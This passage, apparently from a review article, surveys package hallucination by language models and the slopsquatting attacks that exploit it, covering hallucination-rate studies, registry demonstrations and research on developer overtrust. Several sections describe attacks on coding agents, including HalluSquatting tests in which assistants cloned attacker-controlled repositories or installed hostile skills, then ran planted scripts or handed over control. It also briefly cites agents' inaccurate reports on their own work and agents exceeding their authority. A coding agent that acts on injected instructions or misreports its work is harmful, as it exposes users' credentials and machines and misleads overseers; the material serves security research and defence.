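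GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level rate and the lowest generation-level rate. Its generation-level rate is low mainly because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. Excluding those prompts, about 3.1% of its answers contain an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the group. The word "refusal" may be too strong, because Churilov counts replies of "none" as refusals. Spracklen and colleagues had told models to reply that way when a question needed no code, so if Churilov kept that instruction, some of the refusals were correct answers.

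Churilov concludes that leading models in 2026 were about as reliable as the best commercial models of 2024, and that the gap between commercial and open models had closed. The two studies collected package names differently, which weakens the comparison with 2024. Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, without asking the models for lists, and found about 0.7 package references per answer, compared with 3.9 per sample in the earlier study. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same rate of invented names per package reference, but Haiku produced fewer than 3 invented references per 100 answers and GPT-4 Turbo about 13 per 100 samples. Neither the per-reference nor the per-answer comparison can separate a change in the models from the change in method.

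The claim about open models is based on DeepSeek V3.2, a very large model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Small open models still name nonexistent packages far more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had overall rates between 16.1% and 47.9%, even after the correction for standard modules. A developer who runs a small model on a laptop should expect a much higher rate than Churilov's.

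In Churilov's results, models also invented more packages for the machine-written prompts than for the Stack Overflow questions, and more for topics that were popular in 2023 than for older ones. Spracklen and colleagues had also found more invented packages for recent topics, which they attributed partly to training cutoffs. Cutoffs don't explain Churilov's results well, because those models were released between October 2025 and March 2026, when 2023 was no longer recent. A likelier reason is that these topics are less common in the training text, although neither study tested this.

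All five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42%. Most of the other names were rare. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, sharing 344 of the 1,005 names that either of them invented.

### How correct code was counted as false

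The fourth version of Churilov's paper replaces the mention-level rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and the list of 127 shared names given in earlier versions. Those versions reported that an outsider could register 53 of the names, and the fourth gives no new estimate. Many pages still repeat the old figures, including a conference listing from OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, for a talk given a month before the correction.

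The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 references that had counted as hallucinated:

| Reason for removing the reference | Number |
|---|---|
| The import line was correct, but the module and its package have different names | 189 |
| The package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| The registry's naming rules would not allow the name | 44 |
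| The registry checks did not settle whether the package existed | 11 |
| The name was another spelling of a real package | 1 |

The largest group is working code. Python programs load OpenCV, an image-processing library, with `import cv2`, but the package is called `opencv-python`. A program that looks for `cv2` in a list of packages will not find OpenCV and may wrongly report the name as invented. The fourth version uses a table of common module names to recognise such cases. It still treats the name as suspect if a model also writes `pip install cv2`, because that command requests a package called exactly `cv2` from the registry.

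The 51 existing packages were missing from the old lists, which Churilov took from Spracklen and colleagues' published files. If a package was registered after those lists were made but before the model answered, it was counted as invented.

To fix this, Churilov checked each name by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. Comparing dates also prevented the opposite mistake. Somebody had registered 25 of the invented names after the models generated them, so a simple search in November would have classed them as real.

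Standard library modules had considerably inflated the small models' rates, but none of the suspect names in Churilov's data belonged to a standard library. The effect of this error seems to depend on how researchers collect the names.

The corrected rates are still estimates. The table covers only about 1,157 module names, so less common mismatches still count as hallucinations. But the study also missed some package references, because it read only the first name in each `pip install` command and ignored files that list a project's packages.

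### Language, size and coding skill

*Importing Phantoms* compared 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust. It combined 13 tasks with seven ways of asking and ran each combination five times, giving 455 answers per model and language. Its hallucination rate is the share of answers that name a nonexistent package. It checked packages against a list from before the model's training cutoff, on the grounds that a model cannot have learned a package that did not yet exist.

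The rates ranged from 0.22% of answers for Nvidia's Nemotron model in JavaScript to 46.15% for IBM's Granite 3.0 in Python. The averages were 14.73% for JavaScript, 23.14% for Python and 24.74% for Rust. Rates in everyday use are probably lower, because many of the tasks were obscure. One asked for code to draw a diagram on a Tektronix 4051, a desktop computer from the 1970s, and another concerned "StrombergDB", which appears to be fictional. The paper also took Python package names from import lines and describes no correction for modules whose names differ from their packages, so its results may contain the mistake that Churilov later fixed.

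The studies disagree about whether models invent more packages for Python or JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues found average rates of 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript, while *Importing Phantoms* and Churilov both found more inventions in Python. *Importing Phantoms* suggests that registry size may be responsible. At the time, npm held about 3.4 million packages and PyPI about 605,000, so an invented JavaScript name is more likely to match a real package by accident and go uncounted. But npm was already much larger than PyPI in 2024, when JavaScript had the higher rate, so registry size cannot be the whole explanation. Churilov proposes that newer models have learned npm's naming style better than Python's mixture of styles, but nobody has tested this.

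Larger models generally named nonexistent packages less often. *Importing Phantoms* reports a correlation of −0.54 between model size and the rate of invented names, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. It calls this highly significant, but it appears to treat each model's rates in three languages as independent evidence, which would overstate the significance of a result from only 11 models. Meta's Llama 3.1 was one exception, averaging 15.24% in its 8-billion-parameter version and 22.78% in its 70-billion-parameter version.

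Comparisons within a model family better support the idea that larger models name nonexistent packages less often, because the models have more in common. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the larger of two DeepSeek models had a rate of 20.9% and the smaller 39.2%, and the Gemma and Qwen pairs differed by about as much. In Churilov's study, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

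Models that write better code tended to invent fewer packages. The correlation between a model's rate of invented packages and its score on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, was −0.79. The results don't fully support the recommendation in *Importing Phantoms* to use such tests as a quick guide to a model's risk. The correlation with MBPP, a similar test, was only −0.29, and the larger Llama model scored 80.5% on HumanEval but invented packages in more than a fifth of its answers. Models built specially for coding invented packages about twice as often as general ones (26.9% versus 13.6%), but the difference across the 11 models was not statistically significant. Of the three languages, only JavaScript showed a significant gap, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o, a general model that did unusually well.

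### When the request contains a false name

Some of the highest published rates come from tests in which the user names the nonexistent package. Dasu and colleagues found that models accepted made-up npm packages in 94% of tests and made-up Python packages in 63%. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22 of the made-up npm and Rust names it received. Its rate was 4.80% in Churilov's study, where the prompts contained no made-up names.

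Models are much better at noticing a misspelled package name than a plausible but wrong one. Across the 17 models that Dasu and colleagues tested, a misspelled version of a real package name led to a hallucination only 14% of the time. A developer who misremembers a name as a different, plausible one is in more danger than one who makes a typo.

### Limits of the current rates

Churilov's rates come from five models tested in late April 2026, and newer models have since replaced them. Two of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, were smaller versions, and GPT-5.4-mini was run at its minimum reasoning setting to save money. DeepSeek's service may have switched to a newer model during or shortly after the test. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would make the rates too low.

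None of the five could search the web or look up a package before answering, as many coding agents can. *Slopsquatting*, research by the security company TrendAI, compared models with coding agents on 100 tasks and found that reasoning and live web search cut the rate of invented names by about half. The models invented no package names on most tasks but two to four on some complex ones, particularly when a prompt called for several unfamiliar libraries together. The agents still invented one or two on the same kind of task. An average rate hides this pattern and may reassure developers working with unfamiliar libraries, who are the most exposed.

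All of these studies also count a name as correct if the package exists, whatever the package does. Dasu and colleagues give the example of MiniMax-M2.7, which recommended `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals. The `pywfm` package on PyPI dates from 2015 and is for an unrelated machine-learning method. A registry check would pass it, and the developer would install software that cannot read the files.

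## How attackers use invented names

Slopsquatting costs an attacker very little. Publishing a package on PyPI or npm is free and needs only an email address, and neither registry reviews a first upload, as Churilov points out.

### From a repeated invention to hostile code

After publishing a hostile package under an invented name, the attacker can only wait for a model to generate that name again and for a developer or coding agent to install the package without checking who published it. The package manager, the program that fetches packages from the registry, then downloads the attacker's code. The code runs with the developer's permissions, so it can usually read any passwords and access keys that the developer can.

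The best targets are names that models keep generating, like those that came back every time Spracklen and colleagues repeated a prompt. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are even more useful, because one registration could reach users of four companies' models. However, attackers cannot register all of them. Socket, a security company, reviewed the 16 npm names and judged that outsiders could register 12. The other four are the Ember names, which have a prefix that outsiders cannot use.

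### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Slopsquatting resembles two older attacks that also use misleading package names.

| Attack | Where the wrong package name comes from | What the victim wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A person's typing or spelling mistake | A well-known public package |
| Dependency confusion | A company's internal package name, which the attacker has learned or guessed | The company's own private package |
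| Slopsquatting | A model's invention | Often a package that has never existed |

Typosquatters usually imitate the most popular packages, because more people mistype their names. According to Kundu (2026), an attacker published forty npm packages in August 2026, each named with a misspelling of a heavily used library such as React or lodash.

In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's internal package and a higher version number. When the company's build system requests the internal package by its correct name, the package manager may install the public one unless the company has set up its systems to prevent this. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* describes an attacker who gave many packages the version number 99.99.99 so that they would be chosen over internal ones. In another such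 campaign, analysed by Microsoft (2026), the hostile code ran as soon as the victim ran the install command.

A victim of typosquatting or dependency confusion can compare the package's name with a correct one, but a victim of slopsquatting may have no correct name to compare it with, because the model invented the whole package.

It is often impossible to tell from a package's name alone whether an attacker was exploiting typing mistakes or names invented by models. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 differ by one character from the name of a registered package, and those 54 account for 58% of references to the 104. An attacker who registered one of them could catch both people who mistype the real name and people who copy a model's answer.

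### How often somebody registers an invented name

An accident helped Churilov measure whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. In April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of names that all the models had invented. The next day, the list accidentally went into the study's public code repository, and it stayed public until November 7. If publication attracts attackers, people would probably have registered the listed names more often than similar unpublished names.

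Churilov wrote down the plan for this comparison before checking any registry. The plan compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, since these were closest to the published names in how widely models generate them. Churilov then limited the comparison to names of similar length and frequency, which left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones. By November, people had registered none of the 87 and two of the 101, so publication had no detectable effect on registration.

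The comparison could detect only a large effect. People registered about 1% of invented names overall, so one registration among 87 names would have been normal. Doubling or tripling the risk through publication would have produced two or three, which could easily happen by chance. Churilov calculated that the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to about 10.5%, or roughly nine of the 87 names.

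Churilov also gives a 95% confidence interval that rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. That limit depends partly on the two registrations in the comparison group. If there had been none, the same formula would have set it at about 4.2 points. Attackers may also never have seen the list, since people downloaded the archived copy only 20 times. The result is good evidence against a rush to register published names, but it does not establish that publishing them is safe.

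People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, 22 on PyPI and three on npm. This count includes both published and unpublished names. Among the unpublished names, the median delay was 89 days.

| What Churilov found under the name | Number |
|---|---|
| A package with files, which Churilov did not inspect | 22 |
| A package that npm had removed as malware | 1 |
| An empty package whose publisher said it reserved the name | 1 |
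| An empty package under a name that Churilov's paper had printed | 1 |

The 22 uninspected packages could be attacks, researchers' placeholders or ordinary software whose developers chose the name by coincidence. Attackers therefore registered between 1 and 23 of the 2,282 names, or 0.04% to 1%. Even harmless registrations can cause problems for training methods that use the registry to check which names are real.

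The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. Churilov left these out of the 2,282 because the packages had once existed. He calls them natural targets for slopsquatting, since models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware. That seems too strong for the npm names, because npm had replaced the malware under all 13 with its own placeholders, and Socket classed one such placeholder as closed to outsiders. Churilov does not establish whether anyone could register the ten PyPI names again. The malware is also weak evidence of earlier slopsquatting, because its publishers may have chosen the names as misspellings of popular packages.

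### Demonstrations with harmless packages

The two best-known cases are demonstrations by security researchers. In each, a researcher registered a name that models had invented and counted the downloads.

**`huggingface-cli`, 2024**

In 2023, Bar Lanyado studied invented packages at the security company Vulcan Cyber by putting 457 programming questions to GPT-3.5. According to Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the model recommended at least one nonexistent package for almost 30% of them. In a larger study at Lasso Security, Lanyado put more than 40,000 "how to" questions to four models, according to SecurityWeek. Several models repeatedly recommended installing a Python package called `huggingface-cli`.

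Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`, but the package that contains it is `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado published an empty package under the invented package name `huggingface-cli`. Willison (2024) reports 30,000 downloads in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024.

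Automated scanners also download new packages, so Lanyado published a dummy package to estimate how many of the downloads came from them. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes the 30,000 downloads as authentic on this basis. The figure counts downloads rather than people, and a company's servers may download the same package every time they rebuild a program. Some developers may also have guessed the package name from the name of the tool, without asking a model. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* acknowledges that it is unclear whether the downloads came from generated code.

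The name had also appeared in published instructions. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, told users of its GraphTranslator software to install `huggingface-cli`, according to a report by The Register in the AI Incident Database. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed Lanyado's package without consulting a model.

**`react-codeshift`, January 2026.** Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced how an invented package name spread by copying. In October 2025, somebody added 47 model-written skills to a public GitHub repository. A skill is a file of instructions for a coding agent on how to do a particular job. At least two of these skills included an instruction to run `react-codeshift`, a package that did not exist, with `npx`, a command that downloads and runs an npm package in one step.

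When Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on January 14, 2026, it already appeared in 237 repositories, none of them a major project. All of them traced back to the same original, so the name had been invented once and then copied. About a hundred were direct copies that kept the file in the same place, one user had pasted it into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

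Eriksen's empty package received about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five days. A newly registered name normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill. That is plausible, but a person running the same command would be counted in the same way. Eriksen reports that nobody was harmed.

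Eriksen's case weakens one limit on slopsquatting, the attacker's need to wait for a model to repeat its mistake, because every agent that loads the skill gets the false name from the file.

### Attacks linked to slopsquatting

To show that an attack was slopsquatting, an investigator would need evidence that models generated the names independently of the attacker's packages. Reports on real attacks do not always provide this evidence.

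*PhantomRaven Attack Exploits NPM’s Unchecked HTTP URL Dependency Feature* (2025) describes an npm attack campaign that the security company Koi discovered. According to the article, the attackers gave their packages names that models invent, so that developers would install them. The packages then exploited an npm feature that lets a package fetch more code from an outside web address.

In the largest campaign that news reports have linked to slopsquatting, an attacker published nearly 800 hostile packages on npm over about 48 hours in August 2026. Each package looked like a small software library, but when a program loaded it, it downloaded further malware that could steal data and give the attacker remote control of the computer. The original report, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, lists 788 packages. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026)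 counts 789, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846.

Despite its title, OpenSourceMalware's report does not establish that models invented the package names. It says that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names", and it describes no test in which a model generated any of these names. The Hacker News (2026) kept this cautious wording. Loupia's (2026) headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, states without qualification that the packages exploit AI hallucinations.

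Sonatype offers a simpler explanation that does not mention model hallucinations. It found that the attacker seemed to be automating the work by combining recurring terms such as "bnpl" (buy now, pay later) with other words. Publishing hundreds of such combinations is also a strange way to exploit hallucinations, since an attacker who had studied a model's output could concentrate on the few names it repeats.

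The campaign may have had more in common with dependency confusion than with slopsquatting. Many packages had unusually high version numbers, beginning with 35, and OpenSourceMalware found the addresses of Russian payment companies inside the malware. Names that resemble a payment company's internal components would suit an attack on its build systems. This explanation is a guess that neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype proposes. Anyone with a list of the packages could test the slopsquatting claim by giving older models relevant programming tasks and counting how many of the package names the models produce. Until somebody does, it is safer to call this a large malware campaign with plausible package names.

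### When agents fetch things themselves

A developer who copies an install command has at least one chance to notice a strange name, but a coding agent may generate the name, download whatever is published under it and act on it within a single task. The download doesn't need to contain a hostile program, because the agent also reads the project's text files, where an attacker can place instructions for it to follow (indirect prompt injection).

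Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this attack, which they call HalluSquatting, in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. They looked at downloads of GitHub repositories and of skills for personal assistants.

A GitHub address contains the owner's name and the project's name. People tend to remember only the project, so when they ask an agent to "clone" it (download a copy), the agent has to supply the owner. The researchers asked six models for the command to clone each of 15 projects, 100 times per model. For five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, the models named the wrong owner 0.9% of the time. For ten popular projects from 2025, the rate was 92.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to training cutoffs.

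An attacker could not have exploited most of these errors. Often the wrong owner was a real GitHub user with no connection to the project, or an obvious placeholder. In 27% of the answers about newer projects, anyone could have registered the owner's name.

Agents gave the correct address much more often when they searched the web first. In one set of tests with Cursor CLI, the command-line version of the Cursor coding assistant, 93.4% of addresses were correct after a search and 0.9% without one. But the agents skipped the search about a third of the time, and small changes in the wording of the request affected whether they searched. When the user wrote "clone" and the project's name, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and gave a wrong address in 12%. When the user asked it to print a command to clone the same projects, it searched in 2% of runs and gave a wrong address in 98%.

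The researchers then tested the whole attack 20 times on each of six coding assistants, using one recent project. They registered the false address that models most often gave and put a harmless copy of the project there. They changed the downloaded files on their own computers to steer the assistant towards a script that collected fake passwords planted for the test.

| Assistant | Downloaded the researchers' copy | Ran the hostile script |
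|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 | 13 |
| Cline | 11 | 9 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 | 6 |
| Cursor | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4 |

Some of the assistants read the project's instructions and ran the script without any further request. Others ran it only after the user asked an innocent question, such as how to run the project.

The rates of invented names were even higher for skills. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant, gives each skill a title and a separate identifier, and an assistant has to work out the identifier from what the user types. When running Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw chose an identifier that nobody had registered in 127 of 140 attempts to install 14 skills. For one of ClawHub's most popular skills, the researchers made 40 attempts across four models. None produced the right identifier, and 38 produced the same unregistered one.

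Once a hostile skill was on the researchers' computer, the assistants sent the user's conversation to the researchers in every run and gave them control of the computer in 44 of 50. The six failed attempts to take control all involved GPT-5.4 Codex, the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them.

#### What "up to 85%" and "up to 100%" cover

The paper's abstract reports invented identifiers in up to 85% of repository-cloning scenarios and up to 100% of skill installations. Both figures are the worst single results, not averages or estimates of what a typical user would experience.

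The paper does not explain where the 85% comes from. It matches Cursor CLI's 17 downloads in 20 attempts, but Windsurf made 20 in 20, and the models named the wrong owner every time for 53 of the 60 combinations of newer project and model, so the maximum for repositories is 100%. For skills, 100% means ten failures in ten attempts with a particular skill, while the least affected skill had two in ten. The researchers tested 14 skills that they chose as likely to cause trouble, because their titles differed from their identifiers or contained a word that assistants tend to drop, so the sample cannot represent the more than 56,000 skills on ClawHub.

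#### How companies responded

Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted treated the problem as outside their security programmes. GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour. ClawHub agreed that wrongly converted names are a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. But it objected that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because ClawHub also scans skills and blocks malicious releases.

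The objection is fair, because everything the researchers published was harmless and so the scanners had nothing malicious to detect. Spira and colleagues reply that other researchers have got past such scanners with simple techniques, and that another study found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

### Invented web domains

Models also invent web addresses. A user who asks for a bank's login page or a company's developer portal may get a plausible address whose domain nobody has registered. An attacker can then register it, which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls "phantom squatting". A newly registered domain has no record of abuse, so filters that rely on a site's reputation have no basis for blocking it.

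Unit 42 gave two small models from 2025 a total of 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands and collected 2.1 million web addresses. About 37% of the addresses did not lead to a working site, and another 0.61% were already known to be malicious. These rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise.

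The team reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could register, but its own breakdown does not support that number. Most of the failed addresses were invented pages or subdomains on domains that somebody already owned. Only about 87,630 addresses had an unregistered main domain, so the number of unregistered domains can be no higher than that.

Unit 42 then monitored the unregistered domains and found that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the models had generated them. In one case, the attacker used an AI coding assistant to build a set of fake login pages called Montana Empire, on a domain that Unit 42 had flagged 23 days earlier. Unit 42 presents this as proof that attackers are exploiting the models' inventions. The dates show that the models did not learn the domain from the attack, but the case does not establish that the attacker got the name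 from a model, or that a model sent anyone to the site. People who build fake login pages have always chosen names that sound like a brand's real site, and with so many domains on the list, some matches would occur by coincidence.

### Known victims

No published case appears to identify a person or company that suffered a loss because a model invented a package name. The packages that Lanyado and Eriksen published were harmless, and Spira and colleagues attacked only their own computers. OpenSourceMalware and Sonatype advise anyone who used the August packages to treat their computer as compromised, but neither reports how many people used them. Churilov found that somebody had registered malware under one invented name, but does not report whether anyone installed it.

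Attackers may have little need for slopsquatting while older tricks still work. A misspelling of React could catch some of the many people who install it, whereas an invented name reaches only people whose questions lead a model to produce that name. Agents could change this, particularly for new and popular projects, because many people request the same project before models have learned its correct address.

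Some victims may also have gone unrecognised. A company that finds a hostile package on a server can usually establish when it arrived, but cannot tell from the installation record whether the developer mistyped the name, copied it from a web page or got it from a model. An investigator would also need the conversation with the model. Tracing the source may become easier as agents install more packages, because an agent's session record can contain both the model's suggestion and the command that followed.

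## Whether people notice, and how often false assurance results

An invented package or setting does harm only if the person who receives it fails to notice that it is invented. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether people notice. In most experiments, they have tested the related question of whether programmers can tell that code they wrote with a model's help is insecure.

### Confidence in insecure code

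*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an early and influential experiment of this kind. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for short programming tasks that each contained a common security trap. Thirty-three could consult Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and the other 14 could not. Both groups could search the web.

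| Task | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, in C, showed no clear difference. The groups were small, and an analysis combining all five tasks and adjusting for experience fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

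Participants also rated the security of their own answers, and the average rating was higher in the Codex group on every task. Within that group, the people who wrote insecure answers trusted the model most. On the folder task, their trust in its ability to write secure code averaged 4.0 on the rating scale, compared with 1.5 among those who wrote secure answers.

One participant's work on the signing task shows how a person can check code without checking its security. Codex left out a line that loads a library, and the participant added it after an error message pointed to the problem. The participant then wrote tests to confirm that the function worked and submitted an answer that passed them all but was insecure.

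Later experiments have not consistently found that models make code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers scored each working program from 0 to 5 for avoiding common weaknesses. Programs averaged 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. More experienced programmers wrote somewhat safer code, but people with security experience did not score higher than others. One participant admitted not knowing enough about security to judge whether Gemini's code was insecure.

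Jost and colleagues compared the security of the code, so their result challenges only part of what Perry and colleagues found. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also tested confidence. Each of 44 professional developers did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running GPT-4o, and another without it. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to let a program read a user's Gmail account. The researchers told all the developers that security would be evaluated.

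None of the programs was fully secure. When working alone, only eight of the 44 developers disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely. Only three disagreed when using Copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overconfidence was common even without a model, so it is uncertain how much a model adds.

The most common mistakes were missing protections. No developer's program checked that the encrypted connection was to the intended server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different site could have impersonated that server. The connection worked without this check and gave no error. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the code against good security practice, it added the check in 42% of cases. Only two of the 44 developers had clearly raised security with Copilot on their own initiative. One received useful advice and finished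 the task without acting on it.

These experiments show that programmers often overlook a missing protection. Someone using a setting that has no effect must also notice that a protection is missing, but none of the experiments included an invented control.

### Experts judging intrusion rules

In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied how experts judge rules that models write for a network intrusion detection system, a program that raises an alarm when network traffic matches a rule. They contacted 137 researchers and practitioners, and ten completed the study. Four of the ten had at least three years' experience with such systems, and another four had about one year.

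The experts saw rules for Snort, a widely used detection program, along with a map of the network and a list of its known vulnerabilities. They judged 37.5% of the rules positively, but answered "no" more than 70% of the time when asked whether they would adopt a rule as it stood. The paper defines a correct rule as one that could be adopted, but does not reconcile these two figures.

Some of the faults the experts found could have caused false assurance. One rule's alert message described password guessing over SSH, the protocol for remote login, but the rule checked for SMB, a protocol for sharing files. An administrator who read only the message would have believed the system was monitoring for password guessing. The four most experienced experts gave 16 verdicts, 11 of them negative. In the final scenario, 60% of all verdicts were favourable, although the experts were less confident than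 they had been with the smallest network. The rules in that scenario may have been better, or the experts may have found them harder to check.

The experts gave their highest ratings to tools that supplied evidence or let them test a rule. On a five-point scale, they gave 3.7 to a tool that finds example exploits (working demonstrations of an attack) and 3.6 to one that tests rules in Snort. Their trust in letting the system deploy rules by itself averaged 2.0.

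However, adding example exploits to the prompt also led models to hallucinate more. In a separate analysis of rules from many models, the share of hallucinated rules rose from 2.81% to 12.91%. The share with valid syntax also rose, from 67% to 75%, so someone checking only syntax would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in hallucinations. The researchers suggest that models copied network addresses from the exploits, or made mistakes because the prompts had grown from about 7,500 tokens to more than 58,000.

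These rates cover only two easily detected faults: an address that does not belong to the network, and a reference to an unrelated vulnerability. They leave out logical errors such as the mislabelled SSH rule. A rule that applies only to an address absent from the network could load normally and never raise an alarm. The study did not test whether the experts would catch such a rule, because the researchers removed hallucinated rules before showing the rest to the experts.

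### Approving without reading

Interviews in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggest that developers who use AI assistants now think about security mainly when they review code, not while they write it. Their safety then depends on how carefully they review, and some of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code they review.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and changing the configuration of live systems. Of these users, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer can therefore review code carefully and still let an agent change a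 security setting without reading the change.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file line by line, were less likely to approve configuration changes without close review. But a diff doesn't show whether a setting is real or invented, and 51% of respondents said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. Awareness of the risks is not new. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an industry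 survey in which 56.4% of software professionals said that insecure suggestions from AI assistants were common.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners similar questions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

About two-thirds of practitioners were also less likely to approve an action that did not match the task. This helps against an agent that strays from its task, but it gives little protection against hallucinated controls. When a model asked to block repeated logins invents a setting, the setting will sound as if it does that, so the request to add it looks appropriate.

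Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues cite two sources based on behaviour. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, although many of those requests probably deserve approval. In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

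Nobody seems to have published how often developers investigate a suggested package before installing it, although that figure matters more than any other for slopsquatting.

### Three probabilities

The chance that a request to a model ends in false assurance is the product of three probabilities:

P(false assurance) = P(invented) × P(accepted | invented) × P(unchecked | accepted)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that the model invents a control, the second is the chance that the software or registry then accepts it, and the third is the chance that nobody runs a check that would expose it.

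The third factor should count only checks that an accepted invention could fail. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that a registry lookup catches a name that nobody has registered but not one that an attacker has already taken. A developer who only looks up whether a package exists will therefore always find an invented name that the registry has accepted, just as someone who rereads a configuration file will always find the invented line. The formula should treat the invention as unchecked in both cases.

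The table shows which factors researchers have measured.

| Factor | Packages | Settings that software silently ignores | Agents' reports on their own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Measured: 2.2% to 3.4% of answers from five models in 2026 | A few counts from older models | Measured: 37% of reports, on a broad definition |
| Accepted | Measured roughly: about 1% of invented names registered within six months | Certain for a program that ignores unknown names, but nobody has measured how often inventions reach one | Does not apply, because no software checks the claim |
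| Unchecked | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Even the measured factors depend heavily on what the models are asked. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), a study based on Stack Overflow questions, found no invented libraries, and the models mostly recommended mature and popular ones. Multiplying figures from different studies also assumes that the studies involved similar people and tasks. That may be wrong, since a user who asks about an unfamiliar product may be more likely to receive an invented name and less able to recognise it.

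### A worked estimate for packages

Only invented packages have enough data for a rough calculation, and the data cover just the first two factors. Both inputs come from Churilov, who reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 1,098 invented references in answer to 39,969 prompts, and that somebody registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within six months.

1,098 / 39,969 ≈ 27 invented references per 1,000 prompts

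25 / 2,282 ≈ 1.1% of invented names later registered

27 × 1.1% ≈ 0.3 references per 1,000 prompts

About one prompt in 3,300 would therefore produce a name that was unregistered when the model first invented it but that somebody has since registered. An organisation whose developers sent a million such prompts could expect about 300 references to these names.

This result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, mainly because it combines a count of references (27) with a share of distinct names (1.1%). Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,098 references covered 605 names, and 1.1% of 605 is about seven. If each of those seven appeared only once, the result would fall to about 0.17 per 1,000 prompts. If the model repeated one of them 100 times, that name alone would add 2.5 per 1,000. An attacker would choose the names the model repeats most, so a deliberate campaign could push the true figure well above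 the estimate.

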